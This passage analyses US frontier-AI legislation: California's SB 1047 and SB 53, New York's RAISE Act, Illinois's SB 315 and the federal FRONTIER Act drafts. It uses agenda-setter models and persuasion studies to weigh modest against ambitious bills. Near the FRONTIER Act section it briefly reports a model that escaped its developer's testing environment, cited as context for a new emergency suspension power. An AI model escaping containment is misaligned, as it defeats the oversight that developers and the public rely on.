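The legislature supported both bills about equally. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the final Senate vote on SB 53 as 29 to 8. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, so California's record is mostly evidence about what he would sign.

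In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Yet he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most duties. This suggests that size-based coverage was not his decisive objection to SB 1047.

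Governor Newsom's reasons for signing SB 53 were different. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as protecting the public while helping innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that his signing statement also called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. A light law that other states could copy helped him with both aims.

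Industry pressure probably mattered too. Technology companies ran major lobbying campaigns over SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large companies had already made, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports. That was true of testing and safety plans, but companies hadn't volunteered for legal liability.

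Anthropic's position changed the most. It first asked for amendments to SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and a year later endorsed SB 53. Outsiders can't tell how much each side spent on either bill, because companies that lobby in California report their total spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each.

### New York lost a ban and gained an office

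Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor weakened it again.

| | Draft of 3 June 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
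| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Dedicated state office | No | No | Yes |

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* noted that legislators had already cut the audits when California's expert group recommended third-party audits in its final report that June. Bores said the whistleblower section was cut because New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in it. If he was right, little protection was lost.

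The bill that passed still prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. This prohibition was New York's counterpart to SB 1047's ban on release.

AI companies and start-ups then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to make the bill more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, had campaigned for the bill all year and celebrated its signing in December as a victory over "big-money opposition". But Hochul had signed only on condition that lawmakers agreed to change the bill, and she approved the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's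 *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The amendment replaced the original article of law with a new one, much of it taken word for word from SB 53, and removed the ban on deployment. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

The text published by the New York State Senate is a little stricter than California's in several places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, which leaves less room for vagueness than California's requirement to describe its approach. The text also keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it uses SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

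The new law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers. A large developer must register with this office to develop or operate a frontier model in New York, renew the registration every two years, and pay a $1,000 penalty for each day it fails to file. The office has no stated power to refuse a registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement only slightly resembles licensing.

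More usefully, New York's office can make rules. Under the New York State Senate text, it can consider new reporting and publication requirements without waiting for another bill, and from 2028 it must send legislators an annual report with any changes it recommends. California's emergency services office has no comparable power. How useful this power is depends on the superintendent, who could demand much fuller safety information or, if uninterested, do little beyond collecting forms.

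New York gave up a direct restriction on dangerous models and got a small institution that might improve the rules later. This was a terrible trade on the threshold view, which holds that only stopping development helps much. It looks better to someone who thinks governments mainly lack information and staff.

### Illinois put the audits back

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent audit for developers earning more than $500 million a year. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and includes rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication (Davis Wright Tremaine,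 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audits are Illinois's main advance over California. The same law firm says that Illinois goes further on whistleblowers by requiring an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, but California's SB 53 already requires large developers to do nearly all of this.

Illinois' audits recover only part of what SB 1047 contained. SB 1047's auditors would have started in 2026 and checked compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care. They could also have reported that a company's precautions were inadequate. Illinois' auditors will check whether companies follow their own frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according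 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, while trade groups worried about liability, auditing standards and open-source developers, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits. It could have changed its mind about audits, or it could equally have never minded them much and opposed SB 1047 because of the liability.

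California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. As introduced, neither bill would force a frontier developer to hire an auditor. A weak certification standard under SB 813 could leave the public with less protection than no bill at all, because certified developers would still gain the legal defence.

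### Did the weak bills pass because they were weak?

The simplest explanation is that governors will sign transparency rules but not liability or bans. California supports this quite well. The bill's author, the governor and most of the sponsors stayed the same, and the Senate vote barely moved, but the bill that dropped the duty of care became law. New York is even better evidence, because Hochul agreed to sign only if nearly all of the original bill was replaced with weaker text.

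Illinois's SB 315 complicates the explanation that only the weakest bills could pass. It is stronger than either earlier law, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls it bipartisan. Legislators elsewhere had cut audits as too demanding in 2025, but by mid-2026 a governor and two leading developers accepted them, so what counted as modest enough to pass had changed within a year.

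Another explanation is that the fight over SB 1047 helped bring about SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on guardrails for frontier AI. Their report came out in June 2025, and SB 53's findings cite it twice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law adopts key elements of the report. Wiener had begun the year with a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. A California Legislature analysis from September shows that Assembly amendments added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. So SB 53 grew after the experts reported, as we'd expect if the earlier fight had helped.

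SB 53 also reuses parts of SB 1047, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, the anonymous channel for employees and the plan for the computing cluster. Advocates had already spent a year arguing over this language, so they didn't have to start again.

But the experts' report can't explain what Wiener left out. The experts favoured independent risk assessment, but the final law lacks the third-party audits and kill switch included in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Legislators took the parts of the advice that companies disliked least. Newsom could also have commissioned a report without first receiving a bill he disliked, although governors usually need some reason to do so.

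This preparation had a drawback. If advocates had brought a bill like SB 53 in 2024 and Newsom had signed it, California would have had whistleblower protection and incident reports a year earlier. That year would matter if AI timelines are short. But the 2024 version might have been weaker than SB 53, or Newsom might have vetoed it too.

The third possibility is that politics changed between 2024 and 2026, so that almost any reasonable bill would have done better later. Federal inaction gave governors a reason to act. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker complained at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president should have passed similar laws. Companies that already had to comply in California also had less to lose from a second state with the same rules than from one with different rules.

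New York doesn't fit this explanation well. Hochul proposed weakening the RAISE Act in December 2025, well over a year after the SB 1047 veto, so the new politics hadn't made bans acceptable to her. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order President Trump signed that month, telling federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. Hochul's proposed changes were public by the day he signed it, so the order itself can't have prompted them, though she may well have expected it.

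These explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account combines all three. SB 1047 supplied the text, the experts and the experienced sponsors. Removing liability and bans got the governors' signatures. Changing politics then made audits possible in Illinois. The evidence is strongest on the signatures, because Hochul's condition comes close to an open refusal of the stronger bill. It is weakest on politics, because no legislature sent a governor a bill as strong as SB 1047 in 2026.

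### How much four bills can show

Suppose we count SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act as strong bills that failed, and the three enacted laws as weak bills that succeeded. A standard rule for very small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. Under that rule, the next strong bill would have a one in four chance of success, and the next weak bill would have a four in five chance.

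The evidence does not support even these cautious figures. The three laws share most of their text, and each governor knew what the previous one had done, so they are closer to one and a half independent successes than three. All three governors are Democrats in states that Democrats control, so we can infer little from their decisions about Texas or Congress. The count also leaves out every bill that failed before reaching a governor, and most of those may have been ambitious.

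A donor also can't tell from the bills how much difference advocacy made, because the record contains only final outcomes. SB 53's text would look the same whether its chance of passing without its sponsors had been 90% or 20%.

Two strong AI bills passed their legislatures, one by more than three to one in the state Senate, which refutes the common claim that such bills can't pass. In California and New York, the obstacle was the governor, who could veto the bill and had to consider the state's technology industry and perhaps national ambitions. This suggests lobbying the governor from the start, and perhaps keeping a weaker version ready in case the strong one fails.

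### What the laws have changed so far

At the end of 2026, only one of the three laws is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's new office won't publish its first annual report until 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin.

SB 53 has applied for a year, but it gives outsiders little information. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblower reports, but both will contain only anonymised, combined information. A low number of incidents in the first summary could mean that companies had a safe year, that few events met the narrow definition, or that companies didn't report incidents.

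The published frameworks are easier to see but harder to credit to the law. According to SB 53's findings, publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. A new framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law made a difference.

SB 53 is more likely to have made a difference where companies weren't already doing what it requires. Few had reason to send a state agency regular assessments of the models they used internally. Before 2026, a company could also break its own framework without facing a specific fine, or weaken it without explaining why. Researchers could test the law's effect by comparing each company's framework from late 2025 with later versions to see what the company strengthened, what it removed and how it justified the changes. If companies mostly removed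 firm commitments once the state could fine them for breaking one, SB 53 might have made the frameworks worse.

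## Whether a modest law leads to a stronger one or blocks it

If the state laws do little to reduce risk directly, most of their value depends on how they affect the next law. In the worked example, a small effect in either direction could double a campaign's value or wipe it out. Dickens wrote in 2025 that weak rules had led to strong ones "more often than not". By 2026 he called the evidence inconclusive, because he could think of examples both ways and a change in public attitudes might cause both the weak law and the strong one that follows it.

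### How a first law can help a second

A first law can create officials who want further legislation. From 2028, New York's new office must tell legislators every year what it would change. How much such an office achieves depends on its budget and powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of a federal bill from July 2026, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". It also notes that the official in charge could raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, but couldn't lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, the office couldn't extend the rules to them.

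A law can also produce evidence. An audit that catches a company ignoring its own safety plan would probably persuade more legislators than a forecast.

A modest law may also create new supporters of regulation. Illinois's audit requirement will give auditing firms a reason to defend audits and lobby for more. Companies that already comply have some reason to want the same rules for their competitors, and a company that already has staff writing safety frameworks has less reason to fight the next bill.

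Other states can copy a law's text. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia wrote a bill with nearly the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

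### A model in which the first law blocks the second

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a simple model that suggests the opposite. Applied to AI, the model places every possible law on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete halt). The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether a bill passes, most wants a law at 3 and prefers whichever of two options is closer to 3. An agenda-setter, such as a committee chair, can offer one bill that the other legislators must accept or reject.

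With no law in place, the status quo is 0, which is 3 points from the pivotal legislator's ideal of 3. A bill at 5 passes because it is only 2 points from that ideal, while a bill at 7 fails because it is 4 points away. The legislator is indifferent between the status quo and a bill at 6, so a chair who wants a complete halt will offer a bill just under 6, which will pass.

Now suppose advocates have already won a law at 3. The pivotal legislator has exactly what they want, so nothing stronger can pass. More generally, if the existing law is at *q* and the pivotal legislator's ideal is at *m*, the strongest law that can pass is at 2*m* − *q*, so each point of regulation that advocates win first lowers that limit by one point.

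| Law already in force | Limit with the pivotal legislator at 3 | Limit if an incident moves them to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 (nothing stronger) | 7 |

An incident that alarms the pivotal legislator ends the deadlock, as the last column shows. The limit is still 3 points lower than it would have been without the first law. But without that law, there would have been no protection before the incident, and perhaps no duty to report it.

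The first law can also change what the pivotal legislator wants. A law at 2 lowers the limit on the next law from 6 to 4. If seeing the first law work moves the legislator's ideal from 3 to 4, the limit returns to 6. A modest law therefore makes a stronger one possible than waiting would have if it moves the legislator's ideal by more than half the modest law's strength. Nobody has measured whether SB 53 changed what any legislator wants in this way.

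The result depends on the agenda-setter's ability to block amendments. If legislators can amend freely, they will move any bill to 3 whether the existing law is at 0 or 2, so the first law does advocates no harm. The model is also of little use for rules that legislators judge separately, such as whistleblower protection and chip export controls. If a law expires, the status quo returns to 0, and the limit is again calculated from there.

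Illinois is only weak evidence against the idea that a modest law blocks a stronger one. It required audits after California and New York had passed laws without them, but it had no frontier law of its own. A better test is whether California or New York now adds audits to its existing law.

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, studied legislators who know that today's law will be tomorrow's status quo but don't know who will then be in power. They found that an agenda-setter should sometimes ask for less than she could get. Using the numbers above, suppose a reformer could win 6 today but expects the pivotal legislator to move from 3 to 4. If she passes nothing now, she could win 8 later. Suppose instead that she expects opponents of regulation to take over the agenda while the pivotal legislator stays at 3. They could cut a law at 6 almost to 0 and a law at 4 to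 2, but they couldn't cut a law at 3 at all.

Opponents of regulation can reason in the same way. A company that fears an incident will move the pivotal legislator to 5 might support a law at 3 now, because that lowers the limit on a later law from 10 to 7. This could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but their support would be equally likely if they approved of the rules.

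Holding out for 8 also leaves the law at 0 in the meantime. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has little reason to take that gamble, unless they think a law at 6 would hardly reduce the risk.

### What happens when people get a small request first

The best-known evidence for starting small comes from psychology. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. About 17% of those who received only this request agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a small sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and one explanation is that people who do a small favour for a cause start to see themselves as its supporters.

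Later experiments found a much weaker effect. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, pooled results from 120 experimental groups and found that the effect was weak at best. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, also found small effects, with correlations below 0.2 even in favourable conditions. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that several psychological processes operate at once, some of which make people less willing to agree the second time. Dickens considered Beaman's paper the least bad of the relevant research, of which there is little.

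Climate policy provides a more direct test, and the result should worry supporters of modest laws. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants considered only a carbon tax. Others could also consider a nudge that would put households on green electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available, though the two policies don't conflict. The researchers suggest that the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

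In the same experiments, the nudge stopped reducing support for the tax when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Participants still liked the nudge as much as before. An advocate for a transparency law could likewise say openly that the law won't prevent a catastrophe by itself. Press releases that call such a law a historic victory may reduce support for a stronger one.

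Other climate research is more reassuring. In *Moderating Spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found that getting people to focus on their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes raised it. None of these experiments involved a legislature, where members have to think about lobbyists, party leaders and the next election, so they are better evidence about whether the public feels a problem is solved than about how a senator will vote.

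### Lessons from climate laws

Some governments started small on climate change. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) observed in *Policy Sequencing Toward Decarbonization* that California and the European Union supported clean energy before they put a price on carbon. This early support created companies that profited from decarbonisation and lobbied for more of it. It also made clean technology cheaper, which lowered the cost of the stricter rules that followed.

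*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) uses Germany and California to explain how an early policy can remove obstacles to a later one, such as high costs, powerful groups that stand to lose, weak institutions and the fear that other countries will free-ride. Advocates can therefore ask which obstacle a particular modest law would remove, which is more useful than a general hope that it will build momentum.

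A duty to publish a safety framework does rather little by that standard, because it pays nobody and doesn't make safety research cheaper. Audits are more promising, since auditors would become a paid constituency and would learn how to inspect frontier models. A funded agency would address the problem of weak institutions. A group choosing among modest bills therefore has a reason to prefer those that create jobs, skills or powers over those that only require documents.

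But the climate studies have a selection problem. They cover places that ended up with strict policies, and early subsidies don't always lead to strict policies. Texas set a renewable energy requirement in 1999 and built a huge wind industry, but it still has no carbon price. Meckling and colleagues also warn that early policies can lock in particular technologies and hand excess profits to companies that then defend them. The sequence also took well over a decade in Germany, longer than many people in AI safety think they have.

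### What the Great American AI Act offered

A federal bill can block later laws more directly, by forbidding states to pass them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt to pass it, through the annual defence bill, also failed. The moratorium would have given safety advocates no frontier rules in return.

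On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made developers with over $500 million in revenue publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the draft would also have protected whistleblowers and authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

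The audits went well beyond those in Illinois. Auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. That addressed the main complaint about the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies would have had to hire these auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

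In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. The federal law would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and people could still have sued under ordinary law. According to the same article, the federal transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. In the agenda-setter model, this expiry would have returned the status quo to 0 and let advocates bargain again, though three years may be a long time to wait.

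### The case for taking the deal

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thinks the safety movement should have taken the draft much more seriously. In *The Flood*, he describes the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with better enforcement and a stronger CAISI. He admits that preemption is politically difficult and that advocates might reasonably expect a better offer. But he thinks the safety gains were real and that the groups attacking the draft hardly discussed them.

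He thinks it would almost certainly have failed anyway, so he doesn't claim that they killed it. He worries about what other politicians learned from watching. A legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with advocates about, say, copyright might have been willing to propose a trade, but after seeing how Trahan was treated may decide to leave AI alone.

Leicht attributes the rejection to two tactical decisions. Advocates chose to wait because they believed state laws and growing public concern would keep improving the offer. They had also built a broad alliance to defeat the 2025 moratorium, including unions, child safety groups and populists, and most of these allies would never give up state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht calls neither decision unreasonable, but he thinks it is a mistake for nearly the whole movement to make the same bet.

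### The case for rejecting it

Opponents began campaigning before they saw the text. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition asked Trahan on 21 May to refuse any deal that preempted state laws. A petition from ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and others had already gathered more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters.

Their main argument was that states act and Congress doesn't. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, called states a "backstop" for two decades of federal inaction and said that preventing them from acting would be "a generational mistake". Rob Weissman of Public Citizen warned that modest federal rules would quickly become outdated and that Congress probably wouldn't update them. This is much the same worry as in the agenda-setter model, but preemption makes it worse.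 If Congress passes a law at 3, advocates can still try for a 5 in California or New York, unless that law preempts state laws.

They also distrusted the wording. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, organised with ARI's help (State Sen. Michael Moore's office, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). The signatories expected technology companies to use the clause in court against state laws that its drafters hadn't meant to displace. The fear was reasonable, because rules on how a model is used can also affect how it is developed. A rule against chatbots encouraging suicide governs use, but a company might have to retrain its model to obey it.

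On the Monday of the week the draft came out, ARI announced advertisements urging Trahan's constituents to call her, as MacKenzie describes in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. One ad played "Amazing Grace" over headlines linking chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting, according to MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*. Leicht complains that the campaign did not mention the draft's safety merits.

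The ads were hard to reconcile with the draft, which expressly left states free to regulate how AI is used, unless one assumes that courts would read the clause very broadly. Carson was more careful in the *Boston Globe*, where he acknowledged that the draft didn't ban every state AI law. ARI was not the only opponent. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, rejected the draft, and that the Democratic co-chairs of a House AI commission, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

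### Did holding out get a better offer?

Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The comparison below uses the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and its June counterpart.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Any that specifically target AI development | New duties on developers concerning frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
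| When preemption ends | After three years | No end date |
| Check on whether safeguards are adequate | All large developers | Only the very largest developers |
| Emergency power over models | None | Commerce Department can restrict or suspend development, release or internal use |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

The most striking addition is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a written finding, and renewing it would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this power would cover models still in development. Three Republicans sponsored the bill, so within weeks a limited power to halt training had gone from an ambitious ask to part of bipartisan legislation.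 But no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so using the power would depend on the Secretary's willingness to act.

Several critics liked the new version better. Encode's Nathan Calvin called it "meaningfully better", and Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, according to *What They're Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop, and that preemption had no end date. In the agenda-setter model, the lack of an end date is a serious flaw because a permanent bar on state rules removes the fresh start that the June draft would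 have allowed.

This seems to support the people who held out. Rep. Lori Trahan said that criticism had helped make the bill stronger, but she was announcing the support of Public Knowledge, a former critic, and had good reason to be generous. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face is a rival explanation for the stronger bill. In June, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin had defended the draft as a way to keep a patchwork of state laws from putting the US behind China. In July, in a release from Trahan's office, she cited a model that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Houchin backed both versions, so the incident changed her argument but not her position. It may still have made the emergency power easier for others to accept.

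Nobody can separate the effect of the ads from the effects of the incident and the private feedback that the sponsors collected. Groups that sent detailed comments may have done as much as those that bought ads. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the improved bill as pending in committee in September, and it will die when this Congress ends in January unless the House and Senate pass it before then.

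### Preemption after the midterms

November's elections improved the offer again, at least on paper. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, Lau and colleagues report. Obernolte hadn't signed on, and by the end of the month the full text wasn't public.

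A federal floor would give safety advocates nearly everything they wanted from the bargain, but companies may no longer have much reason to agree to it. They wanted a single rulebook, and if California can still go further, they would take on federal duties and still face different rules in different states. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* considers preemption by Congress far less likely now, but it also lists the obstacles to passing any law. Overcoming a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour.

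This makes President Trump the pivotal figure for most bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto leaves room only for light-touch regulation. If the president's ideal law is at 1 on the earlier scale, nothing above 2 can pass, however far Congress has moved. Advocates could get around this by attaching AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the defence budget, because he could then block the rules only by vetoing the whole bill.

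Meanwhile, the administration has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Its December 2025 order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since legislators had doubts about the act long before. Still, advocates who reject a federal deal in order to protect state laws run the risk that states may weaken those laws anyway.

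The two sides came a little closer at a Washington panel on 1 December. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said companies wanted one consistent standard and that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the objective. EPIC's Alan Butler suggested that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Most states would then have little left to add, so companies would get something close to a single rulebook without a ban on state laws. But companies would have to accept the strictest existing rules everywhere, and a state could still go further after the next incident.

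## Whether ambitious demands make modest ones easier to win

A campaign for a ban on superintelligence can make a transparency bill more or less likely to pass, even if nobody in the campaign works on that bill. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's more radical groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

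This side effect could easily outweigh what an ambitious campaign achieves directly. In the worked example, a year spent on the strong bill lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. Suppose the campaign also raised the chance of passing each of ten modest bills by one percentage point, and each bill would remove 0.1 points of risk if passed. That would lower the risk by a further 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 points, twice the direct effect. If the campaign instead lowered each bill's chance by one percentage point, it would raise the risk by 0.005 points overall.

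### Radical demands and radical tactics

A group can be radical in its demands or its tactics. PauseAI's demand for a halt is radical, but the group forbids its members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Stop AI, which also opposes superintelligence, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to press a very moderate demand, that the government insulate homes.

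Michael Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 is harder to classify, because it was lawful but extreme. He told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be annoying.

Much of the research does not separate the effects of radical demands from those of radical tactics, because the groups it covers used both. Evidence that blocking a motorway helps Friends of the Earth is therefore of rather little use to a donor choosing between a campaign for a ban and a campaign for audits, since that donor is choosing between demands.

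### How a strong demand could help or hurt

The usual explanation for how ambitious demands could help modest ones is contrast. People judge a proposal partly by comparing it with others, so a requirement to publish a safety plan may look mild beside a ban.

Ambitious demands may also widen the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can take without seeming eccentric. If respectable people openly call for a halt, a senator who proposes licensing is no longer the most extreme person in the debate. Unlike contrast, this effect could work even if the public's view of licensing stayed the same, because it concerns what politicians dare to say.

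Another mechanism is the door-in-the-face effect, in which someone who has just refused a large request is more willing to grant a smaller one. The usual explanation is that people feel they owe a concession to someone who has made one.

If the public or lawmakers see a movement as one group, they hold a radical's unpopular statement or arrest against the moderates asking for whistleblower protection too.

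In the agenda-setter model, a demand that nobody can put to a vote helps only if it changes what the pivotal legislator wants or could become law by another route. California's 2018 privacy law is an example of the second case. Campaigners had gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on the ballot, and legislators passed a weaker law within about a week so that the campaigners would withdraw it. Companies accepted the weaker law because the stricter measure might have passed. Advocates of a global halt have no comparable threat, so they have to rely on changing minds.

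### Door-in-the-face experiments

Cialdini and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany and got strikingly similar rates, as they report in *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?*

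The average effect across many studies is much smaller. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, found a correlation of about 0.13 between the technique and people saying yes, roughly the difference between 44% and 56% agreeing. The correlation with people then doing what they had promised was about 0.05, which chance could explain.

A second experiment by Cialdini's team matters more for AI advocacy. About 55% of students agreed to the smaller request when the same person had made the large one, but only about 10% agreed when a different person had. About 32% agreed without hearing a large request at all. Each group had only around 20 students, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern fits the theory, since students had no concession to return when the person making the smaller request hadn't made one.

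PauseAI asking for a halt and Encode then asking for audits looks like the version of the technique in which a different person makes each request, and that version failed. The technique would fit better if one organisation asked for a ban and then offered to settle for audits. Even then, legislators may recognise the tactic because negotiating is part of their job.

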